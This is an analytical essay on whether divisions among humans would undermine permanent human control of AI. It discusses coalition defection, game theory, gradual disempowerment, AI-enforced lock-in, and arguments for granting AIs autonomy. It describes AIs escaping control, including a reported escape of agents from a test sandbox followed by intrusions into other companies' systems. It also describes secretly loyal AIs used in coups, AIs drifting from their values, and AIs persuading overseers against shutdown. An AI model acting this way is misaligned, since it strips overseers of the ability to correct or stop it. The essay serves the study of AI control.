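# Does human disunity undermine plans to keep advanced AI permanently under human control?

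## What permanent human control of AI would require

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the standing ability of some humans to set, correct and stop what AI systems do. Much of the research on it concerns how to build an AI that accepts correction and how to detect one that doesn't. Permanent control also depends on a controlling coalition, the set of people and bodies whose continued cooperation keeps AI under human control. The coalition includes the engineers who can shut a system down, the companies that own it, the officials who can order a shutdown and the foreign governments with AI of their own. They must all keep agreeing, or at least not defect. A member defects when it breaks the shared restraint, either by loosening control for its own gain or by siding with AIs.

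Official bodies have mostly defined control by describing its loss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two such descriptions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and the International AI Safety Report describes systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Some advocates ask for more than avoiding this loss. Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay site, calls for powerful AI tools with guaranteed meaningful human control.

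In *Human Control* (2023), the computer scientists Carey and Everitt try to define human control precisely. They start from corrigibility, the property of an AI that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. The condition on influence is needed because an AI that talked its overseer out of ever pressing the off switch would obey every instruction and still be beyond control. But this definition assumes a single overseer. If two overseers give opposite orders, people have to decide whose order counts.

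### Control without alignment, and alignment without control

Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals match what the relevant humans want. It is distinct from control, and either can exist without the other. People can control an AI that does not share their goals, much as a bank uses cameras and till counts to control cashiers it has no special reason to trust. Conversely, an AI might run a power grid just as its users want without any way for people to overrule it.

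Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that an AI that robustly pursues its developers' objectives will remain controllable. They think alignment with the developer is enough for control, though control does not require it. Much of the disagreement over whether alignment is enough is about what the objectives include. If the developers intend to be able to overrule the system, a perfectly aligned system lets them, more or less by definition. If they intend only that it should do people good, it may resist a correction that it predicts they will regret. Uuk and colleagues also describe delegated control, in which an AI acts on what it believes humans would approve of without waiting for a command. They say that fully delegating decisions in this way would lead to a loss of control.

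An AI also has to be aligned with somebody, and one that does exactly what its owner wants will still do so if the owner defects. Solving the technical problem of alignment would therefore not solve the problem of disunity, and it might make defection more tempting, since the defector could rely on its AI.

### Who has to cooperate

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on whether the company that built it will withhold it at signs of trouble, either willingly or because somebody requires it to. A company's staff and owners decide whether it will do so willingly, but requiring it to involves everyone else.

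Inside a company, staff run the monitoring and hold the passwords, while owners can replace a cautious manager with one who takes more risks. Staff can push for restraint. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading AI companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. But staff can also use their access to weaken control. If one employee copied out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the company's safeguards would not cover that copy.

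Companies also depend on one another's restraint. Anthropic has raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development, but Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. A single company that kept going could undo such a pause by taking the lead and giving the others a reason to restart. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives. If the company that kept going let anyone download its model's weights, no later agreement could retrieve the copies.

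Within a government, legislators can pass a safety law, but the executive has to enforce it and the courts have to uphold it. The lead lawmakers behind three American state laws on the most advanced AI called recent misbehaviour by AI agents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Laws of this kind restrain a company only while officials are willing to act on them, so an executive could make them ineffective by not enforcing them, even if they were never repealed.

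Rival states have no common enforcer. American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If one state built AI that the others had agreed not to build, it could destroy the military or economic balance that made their restraint tolerable. Its accidents could also spread abroad, because a national border would not stop AI agents that escaped onto the internet. In July 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other companies.

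Permanent control would also depend on people not yet born. Every member of a coalition eventually dies or retires, and their replacements, who never agreed to its terms, might think differently about AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that ideas in favour of letting AIs succeed humanity have gained some momentum. They mention a 2015 attempt to found a religion, Way of the Future, around the worship of an AI godhead. That attempt came to little, but a single generation that took such a view seriously could give AIs property, legal rights and command of weapons, and its grandchildren might have no means of taking them back.

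So at each level, continued control requires many parties to hold firm, and one defector may be enough to break it, though defections differ enormously in size. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme by Stix and co-authors that grades losses of control by severity (how many people they harm, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). A stolen copy of a weak model would probably rank low on both. The argument from disunity works only if some defections would rank high on both, so that the rest of the coalition could not contain them.

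### For how long, and for whom

"Permanent" control can mean different things. On a modest reading, control must last for the lifetimes of people now alive, or about a century for today's infants. On a much more demanding reading, it must last as long as AI exists, and every later generation must maintain a restraint it did not choose. A plan for this aims at lock-in, a state in which some important feature of the future has become very unlikely to change. On a third reading, control must last until people choose to end it, so a deliberate handover to AIs would be a use of control, not a failure of it. This reading is attractive, but it requires an agreed way for people to choose. Without one, a faction that sided with AIs could claim that the people had chosen.

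It also matters which people. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals are within plausible reach and would not come about anyway. This is broader than a hold over AI systems, since it concerns what people can get done in the world, including by means that involve no AI. On their account it takes four things:

- The party in control can set goals and change them.
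- It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- It has enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs its plans (they borrow the term "requisite variety" from cybernetics).
- Its parts pursue goals that fit those of the whole.

Each of these looks different for an individual, a coordinated group and humanity.

The danger for an individual is closer to losing skills through disuse, since one person has no members who might leave. Chin and colleagues cite trials in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. They solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant.

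The parts of a coordinated group, such as a company or a state, have their own goals, which can drift away from the group's. The group can also lose control by failing to decide. Chin and colleagues give the example of a deadlocked government, which still exists but cannot set goals because no bill can get enough votes. Similarly, the members of a coalition controlling AI could all stay loyal to human control in principle, with every AI behaving well, and still be unable to agree on when to stop a system.

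Humanity as a whole has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop, yet it has managed to address a few shared problems. Scientists detected the thinning of the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is gradually recovering. Chin and colleagues attribute much of humanity's resilience to its plurality, since its many institutions tend to fail for unrelated reasons and one shock does not bring them all down. They worry about losing that variety, and note an estimate that three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for business access to language models in late 2025. Their argument complicates plans to secure control by unifying it, because a perfectly united coalition could make the same mistake everywhere at once.

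Some humans can therefore keep control of AI after humanity as a whole has lost it. Suppose a coalition splits and one faction, with its AIs still obedient, comes to dominate the rest. Most people have then lost any say over AI, but the AIs are not outside "anyone's" control in the sense of the International AI Safety Report, because the winning faction can still correct and stop them. Control by some humans ends only if that faction's AIs stop obeying it too. Showing that coalitions split is therefore not enough to show that all humans would lose control. It must also be shown that division would leave no human group able to stop the AIs.

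### Why shared restraint is hard to keep

The standard model of the difficulty is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes a version with two rival states whose laboratories already fly drones that can kill without human confirmation. Each state can limit these weapons or accelerate. In the table, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and State A's result is listed first.

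| | State B limits | State B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| State A limits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A accelerates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by accelerating whether B limits (4 instead of 3) or accelerates (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so even if neither is malicious or confused, both accelerate and end up with 2 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios and others often describe it, depends on how dangerous the race is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, illustrates this with a laboratory version of the race. In a single round, two unsafe developers earn 2 points each and two safe ones earn 1 each, so racing is better for both and there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, however, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two consistently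 safe players expect 59 points each, while two consistently unsafe players each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Restraint becomes the better joint outcome once the risk passes about 13 percent, although the unsafe move stays tempting in every round.

If racing to develop AI is dangerous enough, the temptation to race can disappear. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed slower speed, *g*. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If both firms advance only as fast as safety research, their profit growth is therefore lower by (1 − *g*)(α − β)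 than if both race. Holding back is worthwhile for both if racing carries an effective disaster rate at least that high. For example, suppose profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both firms raced, and safety research moves at half of racing speed. Holding back then lowers growth by 5 percentage points a year, which is worthwhile for both firms once racing brings a yearly disaster rate of 5 percent.

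Even when restraint benefits the two firms jointly, it may not be stable, because each firm pursues its own advantage. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern in which neither firm can gain by changing course on its own). At intermediate levels of danger, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high levels only restraint is. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain because the longer a firm can hide what it has built, the bigger the lead it can gain before its rival responds.

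This is a reason to doubt that defection is inevitable, but it probably applies to fewer situations than a permanent coalition would face. The model has two firms whose ownership never changes, and a disaster harms both alike. A faction that expected AIs to reward it for its help would not fear the disaster in the same way.

Another obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later gain by breaking. A company may sincerely promise to hold back its next model, but three years later it may have one that would put it far ahead of its rivals. The rivals can foresee this, so they trust the promise less now. Within a country, courts can often enforce such promises. Between countries, enforcement is much harder. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that states may keep arming even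 when all of them prefer peace, because no authority above them can make their promises credible. Jervis also considered a more hopeful case, the stag hunt, in which a state prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the others. States then need to maintain confidence in each other, which is easier than resisting a constant temptation to break the agreement.

AI itself might help make commitments between rivals binding. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) shows how a person who chooses an AI with built-in limits on what it may do for her can use those limits as a commitment in a prisoner's dilemma, without the other side signing anything. However, the analysis assumes that the other side can see the limits, and rival states would have to work hard to make that true. If Assadi (2025) is right, the outlook without some such device is poor. He argues in *Will humanity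 choose its future?* that competition can lead to an outcome almost nobody would have chosen, and that it is hard to see what would prevent this without a world government, strong coordination among states or a strong advantage for defenders.

### The question and the positions

Does human disunity undermine plans to keep advanced AI permanently under human control, even if the technical means of control work?

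- The argument from disunity answers yes: sooner or later the controlling coalition will split, because some faction will gain by loosening its hold on AI or by siding with AIs.
- One reply is that AI can hold the coalition together through AI-enforced agreements, whose terms are carried out by systems that the parties designed jointly for the purpose.
- Another is that control should rest with many separate people and bodies, so that no single defection decides the outcome.
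- A third rejects the aim, as Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, does when he says he would be happy to give even unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who did not share his exact values.

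## The case that a controlling coalition will split

The argument from disunity comes in pieces, from writers who mostly had other purposes. Three of them supply most of it: Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy; Guive Assadi, who has written on how competition shapes history; and the economist Robin Hanson. Their claims fit together into an argument with five premises, though the numbering and wording are a reconstruction:

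1. Humans keep control of AI only while the members of the controlling coalition go on cooperating.
2. The members' interests and values differ, and they keep changing.
3. Sooner or later, some member will gain by defecting.
4. The risk of this recurs every year.
5. People who lose their hold on AI will find it hard to regain.

The conclusion is that human control of AI will not be permanent, however well the technical means of control work.

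### Who argues for which premise

Assadi comes closest to the first premise, since he doubts that we can count on a world government, coordination between states or a strong defensive advantage to keep competition from deciding the future. He points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left before Earth ceases to support life. His argument implies that the chance that humanity survives but does not choose its future is at least the probability that there is no world government, multiplied by the probability that states then fail to coordinate and the probability that defenders then lack a strong advantage. Assadi offers no figures, but someone who put the three probabilities at 70, 60 and 80 percent would have to accept a chance of at least about 34 percent.

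This differs slightly from the first premise because Assadi's bound does not apply to losing control of AI. Obedient AIs could serve rival states and still lead to a future that nobody chose. Also, if defenders had a strong enough advantage, they would not need outsiders to cooperate. Assadi's example is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, who kept their way of life while farming peoples had no ships that could reach them. A state with such an advantage could control its own AIs whatever its neighbours did, although it would still have to keep its own officials and companies united.

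Barnett supports the second premise by comparing people today to 18th-century aristocrats, who could in theory have tried to hold back the industrial revolution to protect their standing. But the aristocrats acted as individuals, and many profited from industry. Barnett thinks people are in much the same position with AI, since most stand to benefit from bringing AIs into the economy even if humanity's relative power declines as a result.

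Hanson gives a reason why even people who agree at first will have successors who don't. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) says that human values have changed faster when human capacities changed faster. If change speeds up and lifespans don't shorten, older people will share the world with younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he treats descendants with values unlike ours as the default, with or without AI. This supports the second premise, but it also makes permanent control less valuable, because a coalition that held together for a thousand years would be preserving the power of people its founders might have detested.

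Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest case for the third premise in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that somebody will inevitably build AIs that fully replace human workers, because such AIs will be much more useful than tools that merely assist people. On their view, a company that abstains only leaves the work to others. Dung relies on a similar claim in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, that if people can build AI that could disempower humanity, incentives and coordination problems will lead someone to do it. Hanson, on The Not Unreasonable Podcast, describes competition as one of the most robust guides to what strange future worlds will be like.

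Assadi uses the rise of farming to show how competition can produce a result that few people wanted. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

Restraint sometimes survives competition. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) replies to Barnett and his co-founders that people can steer technology by choosing which kinds to develop first. Assadi himself notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and they could probably grow richer by relaxing the rules. He suspects this freedom is temporary. It exists because modern societies are rich enough to afford costly preferences, and because technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the practices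 that do worst at any one stage. If growth and invention eventually slow down, restraint will lose both protections. The third premise may therefore be weaker for the next century than for the next ten thousand years.

Barnett also comes near the fourth premise, since he holds that even a very slow loss of control will leave humans no longer in charge if it keeps compounding. Assadi illustrates the commitment problem with two countries that agree one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and so divide the disputed resources 60–40 to avoid fighting. The favoured country is now stronger and can make new demands. The other country can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal. A coalition whose members gain power from AI at different speeds would face this problem repeatedly. Neither Barnett nor Assadi assigns a yearly probability to a split, so that part of the premise is also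 a reconstruction.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* partly supports the fifth premise. It argues that it may be too late to respond once the risk of an AI takeover, or of a coup by humans using AI, is apparent, because powerful AIs or people will be pushing to make it happen. It argues that this does not apply to a slow loss of control, which people could study and respond to as it happened.

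### Four ways to defect

A member might give its AIs more autonomy to win a race. Suppose two rival software companies require engineers to approve every change that AI agents make to a live system. If one company drops this rule, its agents can make hundreds of changes overnight while its rival's agents wait for engineers to arrive in the morning. Its managers don't want to lose control, and they may intend to restore the rule later. But the rival now has to drop its own rule or lose customers. Barnett expects such pressure to favour independent AIs for almost any large task, much as an employer eventually wants a new employee to work without supervision.

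A coalition member might instead use its AIs against human rivals. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a chief executive who replaces his staff with obedient AIs and has them build secretly loyal successors, which then develop military systems and stage a coup. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Assadi asks why a conflict should set AIs against humans when mixed groups of humans and AIs could fight one another. If he is right, members of a faction that sided with some AIs might see their faction as just another side in a conflict between humans.

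Other people will take up the AIs' cause because they think it is right. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), Barnett questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. Salon (2025) imagines petitions and advocacy organisations for "digital personhood", with activists borrowing their strategy from the abolitionists. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett predicts that AIs that have their own goals but are too weak to seize power may themselves try to persuade humans to give them more autonomy. To split the coalition, such a campaign would need to win over only some of its members.

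Human control can lapse through neglect, without anyone deciding to defect. A legislature might cut the budget for inspectors, or a manager might approve an AI's recommendations without reading them because the last thousand were fine. Barnett's account of gradual loss of control is mostly about neglect. He imagines AIs and robots going from producing a tenth of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People stop working and hand the actual work of government to AIs, while keeping their titles. At this stage almost all the AIs are content to serve, though their values are slightly misaligned. Those values then drift, partly through cultural change among the AIs, until the AIs decide they would do better to follow other rules. No AI has to deceive anyone, and Barnett expects most people to tolerate each step because the benefits are so large. He has put the chance of this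 scenario at no more than 50 percent, mainly because people could ask AIs to predict the drift and suggest remedies.

One critic asked Barnett why people would keep using AIs that were visibly gathering money and influence for themselves when they could switch to competitors that didn't. Barnett answered that nobody is likely to build a perfectly aligned AI, so the replacements would drift too, perhaps more slowly. The critic agreed that perfect alignment is hard, but expected people to lose some influence once and then keep the rest.

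If people lose 2 percent of their remaining influence each year, they have 36 percent of their original influence after 50 years and 13 percent after 100. If they lose 10 percent only once, they keep 90 percent indefinitely. Which pattern is more likely depends largely on what the AIs are trying to do. An AI that merely has values similar to ours could drift away from them and have no reason to correct the drift. But if an AI tries to do what people would want after careful thought, it has a reason to look for drift in itself and correct it, since people would want that too. The one-time loss seems more plausible for AIs of this sort, as long as checking for drift doesn't put them at too great a competitive disadvantage.

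### When restraint pays

Defection looks certain in the prisoner's dilemma partly because the players meet only once. Coalition members deal with each other year after year, so a defector faces the consequences of how the others respond.

Suppose a member receives a payoff *c* in every year of shared restraint. If it defects, it receives a larger payoff *d* that year. The others then abandon restraint as punishment, and it receives a smaller payoff *p* in every later year. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the future: a payoff next year counts *w* times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff in two years counts *w*² times as much, and so on. Lasting restraint is then worth

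*c* + *wc* + *w*²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − *w*),

while defection is worth *d* + *wp*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is at least as good as defection if

*w* ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).

The required weight is 0.5 when *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *p* = 1, so restraint can hold even among members who care about next year only half as much as this one. If AI raises the reward for one defection to 50, the required weight rises to 0.96. If the defector wins permanently, the others can never punish it and it collects *d* every year, so no weight on the future is high enough to sustain restraint.

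A weight of 0.96 is high for people who may not be around to enjoy the future. A president who cares only about what happens during her time in office, and has a 10 percent chance of losing office each year, can't give the future a weight above 0.9. Secrecy raises the required weight, because a defector gets the high payoff until the others notice. If that takes three years, the required weight in the easier example rises from 0.5 to 0.79.

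Assadi describes a success in which the incentive to cheat was probably much weaker. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved over by one spot a day, and the fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. A fisher who took someone else's spot could gain a good day's catch at most, and the person whose turn it was would presumably notice.

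States could try to recreate those conditions by making defection less profitable. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing an environmental treaty place large sums in escrow and forfeit them if they break it. In the example where defection pays 50, a deposit of 45 would bring the required weight back down to 0.5. The deposit would do little to deter a member that expected to win permanently, since it would lose 45 once and gain 50 every year.

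The punishment in this model is also poorly suited to a coalition controlling AI, because members punish a defector by abandoning restraint, the outcome they formed the coalition to avoid. The threat works only as long as nobody defects. If a member defects through miscalculation, the others must either carry out the threat and end shared control, or back down and invite more defections. Penalties that hurt only the defector, such as cutting off its supply of computer chips, would work better.

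Even when the condition holds, restraint *can* last but may not, because, as in the stag hunt, a member that expects the others to race does best to race too. The condition also mostly leaves out conscience and neglect. Someone who thinks that controlling AIs is a form of slavery may find restraint worse than any punishment the others would impose, and caring more about the future would then make her more eager to defect. Neglect, such as a legislature forgetting to fund its inspectors, doesn't involve comparing payoffs.

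### How a small yearly risk adds up

The annual break risk, the chance that an intact coalition breaks in a given year, can be substantial even if every member is quite reliable. If each of a coalition's ten members independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of defecting seriously enough to break the coalition, the annual break risk is about 1 percent.

At a constant 1 percent, the chance of lasting 100 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37 percent. The chance of lasting 500 years is under 1 percent. However, there is no particular reason for the risk to stay constant, and the long-run result is very sensitive to how it changes:

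| Annual break risk | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 500 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.7% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| Starts at 1% and falls slowly, to 0.5% after 100 years and 0.1% after 900 | 50% | 17% | 1% | 0 |
| Starts at 1% and halves every ten years | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the middle row, the risk in year *n* is 1/(*n* + 99), so the coalition becomes safer every year. It is still certain to break eventually, because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. In the bottom row, the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years, so the sum is only 20 percentage points. Almost all of that risk comes in the first few decades, and a coalition that survives them will probably survive indefinitely.

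So the five premises do not establish the conclusion without a sixth, that the annual risk of a break does not fall fast enough. Barnett, Assadi and Hanson do not state this premise in this form, though they say a lot that bears on it.

Assadi gives several reasons why the risk might fall. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone invents them, would let leaders prove their intentions. Rich people gain less from taking more, which makes conflict less attractive, although their wealth also makes them better targets. Ending death from old age would allow leaders to stay in place, so a coalition would no longer have to win over each new generation. AIs with stable goals might enforce an agreement long after its makers would have abandoned it.

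But some of these could have the opposite effect. Technology might make deception easier instead of harder. Longer lives would mean fewer successions but also, by Hanson's reasoning, more generations alive at once, with wider differences in values and power. Ageless leaders might therefore have to hold off a growing number of younger people who dislike how they rule.

AIs themselves might also put pressure on the coalition. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett calls a system that denies AIs legal rights "inherently unstable", because humans would have to keep outwitting ever more capable AIs that had every incentive to deceive them. A commenter objects that the same contest would arise wherever humans set limits on AIs, since an AI that wanted to exceed them would look for ways to do so. Even if the commenter is right and loosening control would not end the contest, the coalition would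 still face opponents whose abilities kept improving, and the risk seems unlikely to halve every decade unless the defences improved at least as quickly.

All of this leaves the rate very uncertain, and that uncertainty makes long survival more likely than compounding the average rate would suggest. Suppose the annual risk of a split is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero. The average is 1 percent, but the coalition's chance of lasting 500 years is about 50 percent, compared with 0.7 percent if the risk were known to be 1 percent. If the coalition were still intact after a century, the chance that its annual risk is zero would rise to about 88 percent.

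Control would require much less stability from the coalition if it only had to last for the lifetimes of people now alive. With a 0.1 percent risk of a split each year, the coalition would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, even if that risk never fell.

### Who is in control after a split

Whether a split leaves any humans in control of AI depends on the kind of defection. A successful coup with obedient AIs leaves a few people in control. Companies that loosen control to win a race may still be able to stop their systems, at least for a while. A movement that frees AIs on moral grounds gives up control on purpose. If officials neglect oversight, they keep the legal power to overrule AIs but may no longer know when or how to use it.

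How much comfort to take from a coup that leaves humans in charge is a moral question. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argues that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if a random billionaire took over Earth and killed almost everyone outside his ideological circle, as long as AIs still obeyed him. Another replies that this is disgusting. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes a cruel dictator losing control of a society from people losing democratic control of it. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control, since a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, with or without AI. Individuals do have little power alone, but people have often gained bargaining power by joining together or threatening to stop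 work. A small group whose AIs could do all the work and fighting would have much less to fear from either.

Such a group would also have less to fear from disunity. Present-day rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and any of them may desert. If obedient AIs replaced them, fewer people's cooperation could matter, perhaps only one person's. A lone ruler would have no partners to split from, and if he didn't age, he wouldn't need an heir. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. So a series of splits could end in very durable human control by fewer and fewer people. This is a serious gap in the argument from disunity, though the outcome isn't reassuring. This control would also depend on the ruler's AIs remaining obedient when nobody else could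 check them.

### Whether a broken coalition can re-form

Alliances can break up and form again, and a government that carelessly removes a safety rule can pass another one, but the compounding calculation treats the first break as final. Suppose the annual risk of a break is 1 percent, members repair most breaks quickly, and one break in ten is beyond repair. The annual risk of permanent loss is then about 0.1 percent, and the chance of avoiding it for 500 years is about 61 percent, compared with under 1 percent if every break were permanent. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise and on the share of breaks that people could undo.

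Some breaks would be hard to reverse, such as a public release of a model's weights. Barnett argues that once AIs are legal persons, people could not simply replace them, because doing so would violate the AIs' rights. AI might also make it harder for people to organise a response. *Noah, AI and Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a paper on gradual disempowerment, which warns that AI gives states unprecedented influence over human culture and behaviour, and that this might make it harder for humans to coordinate.

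Neglect is harder to judge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is probably right that people will understand a slow loss of control much better once it has begun, and they may have powerful AI to help them respond. But if the loss is slow, drastic action may never look obviously right. The AIs will be doing useful work at every stage, and anyone who proposes switching them off will have to explain why this year is worse than last year.

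Anyone trying to rebuild a coalition would have to deal with the members who broke it. Some of them would be richer or better armed because they had defected, so they would have little reason to return on the old terms, like the country that accepts 60 percent of the disputed resources and then asks for more. The loyal members would have to decide how much to offer them to come back.

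## The case that AI could hold a coalition together

The argument from disunity fails if the annual break risk falls quickly enough, and *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives reasons to think it could fall almost to zero. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Human institutions break up largely because their members die, change their minds and want things for themselves. An institution staffed by AIs might avoid these problems.

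The goal could be almost anything, such as banning certain weapons, keeping decisions democratic or revering a particular religion. For a coalition controlling AI, the goal would be to uphold the members' agreement, for instance that no member gives AIs more autonomy than the others have accepted.

### How such an institution would work

Later readers of a written constitution have to argue about what its words mean. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the goal as one or more minds, either AIs or digital emulations of human brains, that can look at a new situation and judge what the goal requires. Computers can copy such a mind without loss, because error correction detects and repairs damaged data. Keeping copies in many places protects against accidents. If each of ten sites has an independent 1 percent chance of being destroyed by fire or flood in a given year, the chance of losing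 all ten that year is one in 10²⁰. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack would be likely to destroy every copy.

AIs would then have to act on the goal by commanding the military, generating power and running the administration. Those AIs would have to be aligned, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, but the institution would face an easier problem than AI companies do. Human-level AIs would be enough. Since a dominant institution could ban competing systems, it could use AIs that were slow and expensive to check. Their values would only need to be close to the intended ones. For example, an AI enforcing a weapons ban doesn't have to settle every borderline case as the founders would have, as long as it stops the flagrant violations.

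An AI that works for decades has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals, as happens with people. To prevent this, the institution could make hard decisions with fresh copies of the stored original, giving each copy the facts in a different order and having them discuss the answer. It could frequently reset AIs that don't need long experience for their work, and have less experienced copies supervise those that do.

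Majority votes would deal with random drift. If each of 11 judges has an independent 10 percent chance of erring, the majority will err in about 3 decisions out of 10,000. But voting does much less about errors that the judges share, and 11 copies of one mind might all fall for the same bad argument. A sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, and Finnveden and colleagues consider extreme versions of this that halt progress in philosophy or technology. Making an institution this resistant to argument would have a serious drawback, because nobody could persuade it to correct its mistakes.

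Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It would then need to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival of similar strength or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. At the extreme, it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware that probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched, several times the world's annual output per person. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the yearly cost to about $880 per person. Finnveden and colleagues expect that much lighter surveillance would be enough.

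They are less confident about keeping the AIs loyal than about storing goals and holding off enemies, because they can't rule out every way the AIs might drift. They still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it tried and didn't meet an alien civilisation.

### Why governments have fallen

No government has lasted anywhere near that long, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the usual causes of collapse might not apply after AGI.

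Foreign intervention is one reason regimes fall. Invaders ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also destabilise a state by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. A world government would have no foreign rivals to invade it or set such an example. However, it would require the unity that, according to the argument from disunity, will not last.

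Ageing and death matter because successors often disagree with the people they replace. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AIs need not age, and medicine might stop humans from ageing too. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so longer lives alone would probably do little to keep a coalition together.

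New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. These shifts would stop once people had invented every major technology, and a dominant institution could stop them earlier by banning dangerous research. Neither would help much in the first few decades, when AI would probably be making inventions come faster than ever.

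Rebellion from within would also be less of a threat. If loyal AIs did all the essential work, the institution could survive a general strike or an army mutiny and would only have to watch for active sabotage. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people could still change the system by voting if its designers had provided for that. But this would depend on the designers, because people would have lost their other means of applying pressure.

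### Buying stability in stages

The founders wouldn't have to achieve all this at once. They could begin with an institution that would probably last a few decades, use that time to make it last a few centuries, and so on. This would spread the cost over time, let them learn how to build more stable AIs, and let them put off deciding which values to preserve.

Leaders might want to begin early for selfish reasons. AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that people would live through decades' worth of today's upheaval in a year. Even leaders who only wanted to keep their jobs and die of old age would then need far more stable institutions than today's.

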